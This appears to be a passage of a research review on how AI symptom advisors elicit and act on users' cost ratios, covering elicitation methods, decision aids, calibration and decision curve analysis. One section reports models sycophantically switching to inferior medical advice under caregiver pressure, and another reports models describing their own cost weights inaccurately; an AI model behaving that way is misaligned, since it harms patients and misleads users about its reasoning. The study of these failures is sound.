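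These figures assume that people answer accurately. If the advisor takes the answers at face value and about one in seven is reversed, the gain for the 8% patient disappears. Most of the loss comes from people who think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm but are told to wait. Asking can also drive people away. If 5% of users close the chat at the question and never get the advice to see a doctor, the gain falls from 0.16 to 0.11. The advisor can avoid most of this loss by giving its provisional advice before asking.

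Dong and colleagues built the test into an agent. A language model estimates how likely each possibility is, simulates answers to several candidate questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In the medical task, every correct diagnosis was worth ten points regardless of the disease or patient, so the values were already fixed and the agent asked only about facts. The flight task is closer to asking about cost ratios, because the agent had to find out what a traveller cared about.

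### Questions about facts should come first

The answer to a medical question can change the question about values or make it unnecessary. Suppose that 60% of people with the serious condition have a certain symptom, compared with 10% of those without it. If the 8% patient has the symptom, the probability rises to 34%, and a visit is the right advice at every ratio from 5:1 to 50:1. Without the symptom, it falls to 3.7%. The advice then still depends on the patient's values, but the break-even ratio is 26 instead of 11.5. An advisor that had already asked about 12 needless visits would have to ask again about 26. It should therefore finish the useful medical questions before it asks about values.

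Choosing which medical questions to ask also involves values. The agent in *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) asks whichever question should reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis the most. In simulated interviews based on 469 cases with most of the clinical details hidden, it named the right diagnosis first 5.7 percentage points more often than an agent that chose its questions informally, and it needed slightly fewer questions (9.0 on average, compared with 9.8). But its measure of uncertainty gives no extra weight to dangerous diseases, so a question that separates two common, harmless conditions can score higher than one that would rule out a rarer but deadly disease.

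In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose questions by how much they should reduce the expected harm of a wrong diagnosis. Getting the most severe disease wrong counts three times as much as getting the mildest wrong. They trained one copy of a small language model to ask the questions that best reduce uncertainty and another to ask those that best reduce expected harm. In simulated conversations with 1,000 synthetic patients, 667 of whom had one of the more severe diseases, the first model failed to reach the right diagnosis for about 43 of the 667 and the second for about 30. The second model was also more accurate overall and asked only 0.14 more questions per conversation. A third model, trained to reduce expected errors without regard to severity, did no better than the first on the more severe diseases, so the severity weights seem to explain the second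 model's improvement there.

The patients had only nine possible conditions, and the advantage depended on the length of the conversation. When the models could ask only one question, the severity-weighted version missed a slightly larger share of severe cases (38.5% against 37.0%). The 3:1 weighting is also a judgement about costs that the developers made before the conversations began. It compares one wrong diagnosis with another and doesn't include the cost of a needless visit, so the advisor would still have to ask about that.

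### Established ways to measure preferences

Health economists have spent decades measuring how bad people think various outcomes are. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, define more than a dozen methods, including the standard gamble, the time trade-off and the discrete choice experiment. *Different diseases, different needs*, a study of attitudes to gene therapy, uses another, the threshold technique.

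| Method | What the person does | Use in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Chooses between living in a given state of health and a gamble on full health or immediate death, with the odds changing until the two seem equal | Slow, and unsuited to minor harms |
| Time trade-off | Says how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state of health | Slow, and unsuited to minor harms |
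| Threshold technique | Chooses between two options while one risk goes up or down, until they switch | Good, since one or two steps may be enough |
| Discrete choice experiment | Makes a series of choices between options that differ in several ways | Too long for one piece of advice, but good for studying groups |
| Regret scales | Rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret each error | Quick, but too coarse for low thresholds |

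The standard gamble can produce a cost ratio. Someone who would accept a 2% risk of death to avoid a late diagnosis and a 0.1% risk to avoid a needless biopsy has a ratio of 20:1. But most people would presumably accept no risk of death to avoid a wasted afternoon at the doctor's, which would make their ratio infinite. The time trade-off has the same problem, because few people would give up part of their life to avoid a single appointment.

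In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010), Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues call both methods time-consuming, mentally demanding and prone to bias. They suggest instead asking the doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a treatment that turned out to be necessary, and how much they would regret giving one that turned out to be unnecessary. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 would regret the first error twice as much as the second, which gives a threshold of 33%.

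This works well enough when the threshold is around 33%, but it is unreliable at the low thresholds that symptom advice usually needs. If a user rates a missed illness at 100, rating a needless visit at 5 gives a ratio of 20:1, and rating it at 10 gives 10:1. Those ratios lead to opposite advice when the chance of illness is 8%, yet few people can mean anything very precise by the difference between 5 and 10.

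The threshold technique suits a conversation best. The question about 12 or 13 visits is one step of it, set at the number where the advice changes. The advisor can then ask about 5 or 50 visits if it expects the probability to change later or the user has several decisions to make. *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* also rates the threshold technique among the most promising methods of its type, along with the standard gamble and time trade-off, although its ratings are for drug development.

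People seem to like choosing between concrete options. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, had 123 people try five methods for choosing a treatment for an imaginary progressive disease. Repeatedly choosing between two treatments got an average satisfaction score of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the standard gamble, 3.0 for the time trade-off and 2.9 for dividing 100 points among the treatments' features. Participants found choosing between pairs no simpler than the standard gamble but thought it expressed their preferences better. Most participants had university degrees, and liking a method doesn't make its results more accurate.

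### What decision aids achieve

Shared decision-making, in which a clinician and patient choose together using the evidence and what the patient values, has a much larger body of trials behind it. Many of them tested decision aids, such as leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, decision aids had these effects:

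| Outcome | Effect | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 75% more likely | 21 |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 |
| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

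The reviewers had high certainty in the results for knowledge, risk perception and passivity, and moderate certainty in the result for matching values. An extra minute and a half is a small addition to an appointment, and reading an aid beforehand added no time. However, Jordan (2024) notes in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. We therefore know that people choose more in line with what they say they value, but not whether they end up better off by their own standards.

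Decision aids give information as well as asking about values, so we can't tell from the Cochrane results how much the asking contributes. Witteman and colleagues examined the asking separately, in trials of 43 methods for helping people clarify their values. Exercises that made people state what mattered to them reduced the share of choices that conflicted with their values by about 4 percentage points, compared with no exercise or just encouraging them to think about it. Helping about 4 people in 100 is worth asking one question, but it would be hard to justify a long questionnaire.

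The best results came from methods that calculate which option fits the person's ratings, which is what an advisor would do with a cost ratio. Part of that advantage could come from how researchers score the results, since a tool that recommends the option matching your ratings will tend to produce choices that match them.

Users' impressions are also a poor guide to whether asking has helped. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) added a series of tailored choices to a decision aid. People's decisions matched their values better, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less torn about the decision.

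### How much people differ

Surveys about cancer tests show that people's cost ratios differ widely. If nearly everyone had a similar ratio, the advisor could use the average without asking. In 2000, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues asked 479 American women how many false positive mammograms would be acceptable for each life saved. According to *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review for Canada's screening guideline, 80% of the women accepted 100 or more, 63% accepted 500 or more, and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. The reviewers were concerned about bias in this evidence.

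Newer studies have used choices between tests instead of direct questions. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* puts the average at 205 false positives per life saved and cites an earlier breast screening study that found 48. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered people a bowel scan that would find more disease but raise more false alarms. They counted false alarms per extra case found instead of per life saved:

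| Group | False alarms accepted per extra cancer found (median) | Per extra polyp found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| Health professionals | 1,250 | 6 |

False alarms per life saved and false alarms per missed cancer aren't directly comparable. If one missed cancer in ten led to an avoidable death, 500 false alarms per life saved would be 50 per missed cancer. An advisor therefore has to convert a figure per life saved before using it as a cost ratio.

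The 4,250:1 ratio also may not reflect anyone's considered judgement. It was the highest figure on offer, and choosing it meant accepting an 85-percentage-point higher chance of a false alarm for a 1-in-5,000 higher chance that the scan would find a cancer. Each false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, and participants learned that about 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would perforate eight or nine bowels for each extra cancer found. Some participants had refused to set any limit, but about a third of them changed their minds when Boone and colleagues stressed the possible harms.

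A false alarm also harms some people more than others. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had received a false positive. Seven called it the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most saw it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% would go to screening again.

### How the question changes the answer

Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016), in *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, described symptoms, the risk of cancer and the test involved to 3,469 people in British GP waiting rooms, and asked whether they would want the test. 87% said yes when the risk was 1%, and 89% when it was 10%. Wanting a test at a 1% risk implies a cost ratio of at least 99:1, so most people appear to have a ratio at least that high.

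The answers for pancreatic cancer make that reading doubtful. People were told that early detection doesn't necessarily improve survival, which should raise the threshold considerably, yet about 90% still wanted the test at every level of risk. They may value knowing for its own sake, or they may say yes to any free test they're offered. An advisor that only asked "Would you like to get this checked?" would get a yes from nearly everyone and learn little about their costs.

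Hollinghurst and colleagues also asked how much people would pay for the test, hoping to separate strong preferences from weak ones. Only the amounts for a chest X-ray rose clearly with the risk. They started the bidding at random amounts because people's final answers tend to move towards the first number they hear. An advisor that mentions 12 visits might create the same bias, since a user could take 12 as a hint about what is normal.

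A small Irish study seems to point the other way. In *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, Quinlan, O'Brien and colleagues (2018) used the standard gamble to measure how 35 healthy women valued 11 possible outcomes of having breast symptoms. They then calculated that 25 of the women should prefer a period of waiting to immediate referral.

But this result depends heavily on the probabilities used. In the calculation, 6% of women who were referred would turn out to have cancer. Of those who waited, 34% would return to the doctor and 10% of that group would have cancer, which is only 3.4% overall, as if waiting prevented some cancers. When Quinlan and colleagues raised the 10% to 18%, which makes the two totals almost equal, the calculation favoured waiting for only 10 women, even though the women's answers about their values hadn't changed. An advisor that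 converts a user's answers into a recommendation can hide a factual error in the same way, so it should tell the user which option their answers favour and check that they agree.

Practical details also matter. *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, a choice experiment with 3,013 people, found that waiting times and the cost of the test influenced decisions most. More people declined testing when the risk was 1% or lower, even though they saw only the symptoms, not the risk figure.

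An advisor should ask about the real decision, with the actual risk, delay and price, instead of asking for an abstract cost ratio. If the user hesitates, it can reframe the same facts by saying that 92 of 100 people who wait would be fine. A user who then switches answers has no stable preference on this point, and the advisor should use a default. The second question takes only a few more seconds, much less than the 19 minutes or so that the answer is worth to a patient with an 8% risk.

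### Fear, other people and users who don't want to choose

Frightened users tend to want tests even when illness is unlikely. In interviews for *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, Australians said worry about cancer was a strong reason to seek tests even for low-risk symptoms, and few were concerned about the tests' risks. The advisor shouldn't dismiss this as irrational, because worry is a real harm of waiting. Suppose a missed illness is 10 times as bad as a needless visit, so the patient with an 8% chance of illness should wait. If two weeks of worry are half as bad as a needless visit, they add 0.5 to the cost of waiting, whether or not the patient is ill. The four-cost formula then gives a ratio of 10.5 / 0.5, or 21:1, and the patient should go.

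The advisor should check two things before relying on that argument. The fear may come from a wrong idea of the risk, so the advisor should give the probability first and see whether the worry remains. A visit may also fail to bring relief. In the study by Gram and colleagues, 29% of women with a false positive mammogram were still anxious about breast cancer 18 months later, compared with 13% of women with a negative result.

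Some users ask on behalf of a child, a partner or an elderly parent. The consequences that matter are then mainly the patient's, and the user may weigh them differently. The gap between patients and professionals in the bowel scan study shows how much two well-meaning groups can disagree. If the patient is nearby and able to answer, the user can ask them. Otherwise the advisor should ask the user what the patient would want, rather than what the user would regret. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes a hospice decision tool with one set of questions for the patient or their representative and another for the doctor. A small child has no settled view about needless appointments, so the parent has to judge, and a cautious default is a sensible check on a parent who would rather wait.

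Other users just want to be told what to do. Decision aids make passivity less common but don't eliminate it, and pressing a reluctant person for a cost ratio would probably produce a poor answer. For these users, the advisor should use a default ratio and say so. It could tell the 8% patient, "I'd see a doctor, because I'm assuming that missing a serious illness would be much more than 12 times as bad as a wasted trip. If that seems wrong to you, waiting is reasonable too." The explanation matters because a bare "see a doctor" would make the advisor's assumption about costs look like a medical fact. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues warn in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* that patients may mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy.

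### Do models know when a question is unnecessary?

Li, Lin and colleagues tested the shared-action rule on 4,320 tasks in which a group had to share out objects, schedule a meeting, choose an apartment or match people into stable pairs. Some tasks left out a preference or an objective, and others had requirements that might be impossible to meet. Each task was paired with another that had the same kind of gap or constraint, so that the model could act anyway in one but had to ask a question or propose a change to the requirements in the other. A program computed the correct response to each task.

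OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It got about 14% of those tasks wrong and less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Both models were good at recognising real obstacles but often mistook harmless gaps for them.

On half of the tasks, Li, Lin and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra exactly what its answer had to contain, which raised its accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when they also had it write out its evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. A general reminder about when to intervene added little once the requirements were spelled out.

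None of the tasks were medical, and they were simpler than giving medical advice. A missing preference had only two possible values, and the model didn't have to estimate any probabilities. It was also visible in the task that a preference was missing, whereas someone who describes a cough to a chatbot gives no sign that a cost ratio is missing. A medical advisor may therefore have the opposite fault and give advice without noticing that it depends on the user's values.

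Writing out the evidence should help with both faults. Before deciding whether to ask, the advisor would write down its advice at 5:1 and at 50:1. For the 8% patient, the two would differ, which would show that the advice depends on a preference nobody has stated. For someone at 40%, the advice would be to see a doctor at either ratio, and the advisor could say so at once.

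## Does the advisor act on costs once it is told them?

Learning a user's cost ratio helps only if the advisor acts on it, for example by sending the patient with an 8% risk to the doctor at 20:1 but not at 5:1. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, the GPT and DeepSeek models' decisions came close to matching the stated ratio when the models could reason before answering. Models have done worse in studies that used other decisions, wordings and kinds of preference.

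### Stating the costs of a wrong diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to decide whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying baby had colic. They could answer yes or no, or defer the diagnosis. Using much the same method as in the triage study, the researchers inferred two ratios from each model's decisions: the cost of a miss and the cost of deferring, each relative to the cost of a false alarm.

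The researchers then stated all three costs in the prompt and measured how far each ratio moved from the model's default towards the stated value. They used a logarithmic scale, so if the default is 5:1 and the prompt states 20:1, a move to 10:1 is halfway. At 10:1, the advice for the 8% patient is still to wait, although the patient's own ratio of 20:1 calls for a visit.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the stated ratio most often, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning most often fell short, and Llama most often went too far. In a minority of settings the ratio moved the wrong way. This was most likely with DeepSeek-R1, and more common with the cost of a miss than with the cost of deferring. A user who tells such a model that a miss would be worse than it assumes could therefore get less cautious advice.

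These results are worse than those of the triage study, which used newer models, described the costs in ordinary language and didn't let the models defer. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### What models report about their own costs

An advisor that uses a default cost ratio should tell the user what the ratio is, but asking the model is a poor way to find it. The researchers asked each model what the relative costs should be, then checked how many of its decisions those costs would have produced, given the model's own probabilities. They ran the same check on the costs inferred from its behaviour.

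| Model | Decisions matching the costs it reported | Decisions matching the recovered costs | The same, after the prompt supplied the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The 24% exaggerates the problem. The costs that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported matched none of its diabetes decisions, but they matched an average of 32% in the other three domains. A model could also give a sensible answer about what the costs "should be" and still decide differently. The recovered costs also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, all four models tended to report weighting misses more heavily than their decisions implied. If an advisor tells the 8% patient what cost ratio it is assuming, it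 should take that ratio from the rule that produced the advice, not from the model's description of itself.

When the prompt gave the true probability, the models followed a single rule almost perfectly (last column), but it was a different rule from the one they had followed without it. They deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. When the researchers assumed that the costs had stayed the same, their predictions of how much the better probabilities would improve decisions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 once the predictions allowed for the change in costs. A developer who gives a model the output of a risk calculator may therefore change its threshold by accident.

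Stating the costs can also change the probability a model gives. When the researchers repeated the same probability question, the answers typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. When they added costs to the question, the answers differed from the originals by 11 to 22 points, and Llama's changed the most. The chance that someone is ill doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss the illness, so an advisor should estimate the probability before it is given any costs.

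### The mirror test

Liu and colleagues examined whether models respond to the meaning of a cost ratio or just to the size of the number. They gave four open models, two small and two larger, the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was HIGH or LOW. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three wordings. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they could detect a shift even when the answer stayed the same.

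Their mirror test increases the cost of each error in turn:

| Change in the prompt | What should happen to the threshold | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm | Falls from 33% to 5% | HIGH becomes more likely |
| A false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss | Rises from 67% to 95% | HIGH becomes less likely |

A model that only reacts to a bigger number will shift its answers in the same direction whether misses or false alarms become more costly. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. Both were larger models with the original wording, which spelled out what a false negative and a false positive were. For Llama 3.1 70B, making misses more costly roughly doubled the odds of HIGH, and making false alarms more costly cut them by about a fifth. The same two combinations did best when all the ratios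 were checked in order, with answers moving the right way on both sides for 78% of patients with Llama and 85% with Qwen 2.5 32B.

Both larger models failed with the other two wordings, although the meaning was the same. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis some number "fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert, Qwen became less likely to answer HIGH as misses became more serious. This result depends somewhat on the numbers chosen, since Llama did move in opposite directions with the other wordings when the comparison was between 2 and 10. But users will describe their preferences in their own words, and an advisor can't rely on them to choose the wording that works.

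Liu and colleagues could tell perfectly from the models' internal activity which error the prompt had made more costly, though partly because the two kinds of prompt used different words. They could also recover each patient's risk from this activity about as well as conventional prediction models do. When the costs changed, the larger models' answers tended to shift more for the patients whose cases also produced larger shifts in internal activity (correlations of up to 0.73). In the smaller models the correlation was negative. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the models encoded the costs and often failed to combine them properly with the risk.

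The study is weak evidence about the best current models, because the four it tested are old and had to answer in one word without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also hardly adjusted in the triage study when they couldn't reason first. Another problem is that the possible answers, HIGH and LOW, describe a risk rather than an action. A woman's risk of diabetes doesn't depend on the cost of missing it, so ignoring the costs was a defensible way to answer the question.

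### Acknowledging a preference without acting on it

Patients usually express their values in broader terms than a cost ratio. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements about the patient's values to two case descriptions, one of a patient having chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort. One such statement was that quality of life mattered more to the patient than living longer. Four models answered each case once with each of 12 statements and once with no stated preference, for 104 trials. Each model also rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

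The models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial that included them, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but it is 13% to 27% on the study's own index. Basu specified in advance which way the rating should move for eight of the statements. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved that way every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's did 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did 63% of the time.

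It is hard to say whether these shifts were too small, because nobody established how far the recommendations should have moved. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think of natural remedies. Claude and Gemini also started at an average of 2 out of 5, which left little room to become more conservative. With two cases and no outside rater, a model could have changed its advice substantially without changing its score, or the reverse.

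Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the chest discomfort case. Making the model score every option against the patient's values raised the share of correct moves from 50% to 63%, which is one more statement out of eight. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning reduced the average shift slightly. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. The safest conclusion is that an advisor's claim to have considered someone's preferences is no evidence that its advice reflects them.

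### Giving way to the user

An advisor can also respond too much to what a user wants. Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied it using 450 cases in which a simulated caregiver asked about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. Each case had an option supported by clinical guidance and an inferior alternative. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference, and in others, with the same medical facts, the caregiver kept asking for the inferior option for up to five turns.

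Mishra and colleagues measured how often models that began with appropriate advice later gave inappropriate advice. Asking for the inferior option raised this rate by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Most failures appeared only after the first answer, so a test that stops there would miss them. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases in its first response, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn.

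The size of the effect is uncertain because another language model was used to judge the advice. On a matched subset of conversations, the inferior preference raised the rate by 47 points under the model's ratings, but by 20 and 17 points under those of two medical trainees. The simulated caregivers were also more persistent than many real ones would be.

The models hardly distinguished between a patient's own preference and a caregiver's. In matched cases about older adults, a preference for the inferior option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35 percentage points when the patient expressed it and by 33 when an adult child did. Few replies to caregivers asked what the patient wanted or recommended finding out. An advisor that takes a cost ratio from whoever is typing would have the same fault.

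Mishra and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from their results whether the models changed their view of the facts or just gave in. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, while still objecting to it. It changed its advice without changing the facts it stated. A user would find it harder to notice if a model played down the danger instead.

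An advisor can respect a preference by letting it change the cost ratio, but letting it change the probability would be giving way to it. If the patient with an 8% risk hates going to the doctor, their ratio may fall below 11.5, which would make waiting reasonable. At a 40% risk, the ratio would have to fall below 1.5. The advisor should still report the 40% and explain that waiting makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed serious illness is hardly worse than a wasted trip.

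Telling the models to put the patient first helped only partly. In the children's cases where the caregiver preferred the inferior option and was persuasive, this instruction reduced the rate of inappropriate advice from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't reliably act on costs, the developer can have ordinary code apply them instead. The model first estimates the probability from the medical facts, in a conversation that mentions neither costs nor what the user would like to do. The code then converts the user's cost ratio R into a threshold, 1 / (1 + R), and compares the probability with it. Finally, the model explains the result. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues recommend a version of this for hospitals, with a cut-off chosen from local cases. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune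 the model to weigh costs correctly, as Yamin and colleagues do in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*.

When code sets the threshold, a ratio of 20:1 has the same effect however the user phrased it, provided the advisor recorded it correctly. A user who pushes back can change the advice only by reporting new facts or a different ratio. The user's wishes can still affect the advice, because someone who wants to avoid the doctor may describe their symptoms as milder than they are.

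Code can also handle several conditions that differ in how bad they are to miss, which a single threshold can't. Suppose the 8% consists of a 2% chance of an illness that would be 50 times as bad to miss as a needless visit, and a 6% chance of one that would be 5 times as bad. The expected harm of waiting is then 0.02 × 50 + 0.06 × 5 = 1.3 needless visits, and the expected harm of going is 0.92, so the patient should go. If both illnesses were only 5 times as bad to miss, the patient should wait.

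All this depends on the probability. Several companies now sell models that answer a fixed question with a probability for each permitted answer, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of one in October. The developer must set the threshold, and Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, saw people leave it at 0.50, which implies a cost ratio of 1:1, without checking whether that suits the task.

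In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these systems on questions with known answers, such as the chance of drawing a red token from a bag with 12 red tokens out of 20. They compared each system's decisions at thresholds from 10% to 90% with the decisions the exact probability would give. On both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, three systems did worse than a rule that ignored the description of the bag and used the base rate. OpenAI's system got 0.1% of decisions wrong with yes-or-no questions and 16.5% with multiple-choice questions, compared with 13.9% for the base-rate rule. Another system changed 6.5% of its decisions when the researchers repeated the questions about 11 days later under the same model name.

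Most of these systems ranked the probabilities well but put them on the wrong scale, which recalibration can correct. After a one-number correction, 12 of the 13 beat the base rate with at least one form of question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a task where a wrong automatic action cost ten times as much as a human review. Recalibrating one model while keeping the same threshold reduced the average cost per item from 0.99 reviews to 0.79. Sending every item to a reviewer would have cost 1, so the uncorrected model saved only 1%.

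Using uncorrected probabilities can be worse than ignoring the costs. In *TypedBench* (2026), the two models that prioritized support tickets most accurately made costlier decisions when the software combined their probabilities with the costs than when it used their top answer. This happened as soon as giving a ticket too low a priority cost more than giving it too high a priority. The same model could also overestimate probabilities on one question and underestimate them on another, so developers need a separate correction for each question.

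Medical probabilities are much harder to check than bags of tokens. A hospital with one fixed cost ratio needs the model's probabilities to be accurate mainly near one threshold, but if an advisor accepts ratios from 5:1 to 50:1, they must be accurate from about 17% down to 2%. Suppose developers collect 500 cases that the model gives a 2% risk of illness. If the model is right, about 10 of those people will be ill, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. The developers therefore couldn't tell whether the true risk was 1%, where the break-even ratio is 99:1, or 3%, where it is about 32:1.

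The wording of the final advice also needs checking. If the code's answer is to wait but the model adds that the patient should see a doctor just to be safe, the patient will probably go, and the model's threshold will have replaced the one the patient chose.

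## Can the advisor show what each threshold would mean instead of choosing one?

An advisor could show what would follow from each plausible threshold and let the user choose. Researchers who evaluate prediction models already do something like this for whole populations, since doctors and patients rarely agree on one threshold. Their method, decision curve analysis, can show whether a model is worth using, but not which threshold to use. A person with symptoms also needs a simpler display.

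### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed comparing models by the consequences of acting on them. Suppose a model assesses n people at a threshold t and flags TP people who have the condition and FP people who don't. Its net benefit is

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds of the threshold, which is one divided by the cost ratio. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares these odds to the exchange rate an importer needs to calculate profit when income and expenses are in different currencies.

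The derivation in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) starts with the model's total value, B × TP − C × FP, where B is the benefit of flagging an ill person and C is the cost of flagging a healthy one. Dividing by B expresses this value in units of true positives. For anyone whose threshold t reflects their costs, C / B equals t / (1 − t).

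Suppose 1,000 people consult an advisor and 100 of them have the condition:

| Threshold | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 380 | 0.092 − 0.380 / 19 = 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 0.080 − 0.180 / 9 = 0.060 | 0 |

Acting on no one always has a net benefit of 0. At the 10% threshold, using the model is as good as finding 60 of the ill people per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Compared with acting on everyone, the model misses 20 ill people but avoids 720 false alarms. This threshold counts one miss as nine false alarms, so the 20 misses are as bad as 180 false alarms, and the model's advantage is equivalent to avoiding 540 false alarms.

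### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw a decision curve, a researcher repeats this calculation for many thresholds and plots net benefit against the threshold. The plot includes a flat line at zero for acting on no one and a falling line for acting on everyone. The falling line starts at the prevalence and reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 10% in this example. The reader picks a threshold on the horizontal axis and sees which line is highest there.

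Vickers and colleagues work through an invented study of men with a raised result on a prostate cancer blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. The model's line is the highest except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is slightly better. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, so hardly anyone would want one at such a low risk, and Vickers and colleagues conclude that doctors should use the model. For a suspicious mole, where a biopsy is much safer, a 2% threshold might be reasonable, and the same curve would support biopsying everyone. Decision curves can also show that a model is harmful. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

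The developers of a symptom advisor could use a decision curve in the same way. If users' cost ratios run from 5:1 to 50:1, their thresholds run from 16.7% down to about 2%. An advisor whose line is highest throughout that range is worth offering to all of them, even if nobody knows any particular user's costs. If the lines cross within the range, the advisor is worth offering only to some users.

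Someone still has to choose the range of thresholds to show. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* tells researchers to choose the threshold or thresholds before the analysis, after consulting clinical experts and groups of patients. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, checked 50 articles with decision curves and found that 54% had not selected an appropriate range.

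### Why the curve can't choose the threshold

In the worked example, net benefit is higher at the 5% threshold than at 10%, which makes 5% look like the better choice. Kerr and colleagues warn against this reading, and Vickers and colleagues call it a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". The two figures use different exchange rates, because a false alarm counts as 1/19 of a true positive at 5% and 1/9 at 10%. A fair comparison keeps the person's cost ratio fixed and changes only the cut-off:

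| Person's cost ratio | Net benefit with a 5% cut-off | Net benefit with a 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 19:1 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 50:1 | 0.084 | 0.076 |

Someone with a ratio of 9:1 does better with the 10% cut-off, and someone with a ratio of 19:1 does slightly better with the 5% cut-off. The decision curve plots the 0.060 from the first row and the 0.072 from the second, but these two values aren't comparable.

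A researcher can draw a decision curve from only predicted risks and outcomes, which contain no information about costs, as Wynants and colleagues also pointed out. Net benefit is normally highest at a threshold of zero and falls as the threshold rises. Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit would therefore mean acting on everyone, whatever the disease.

Some researchers instead look for the threshold where the model's lead over the two simple policies is largest. For a calibrated model, that threshold always equals the prevalence. This method therefore gives the same threshold as the Youden index and, like that index, ignores costs.

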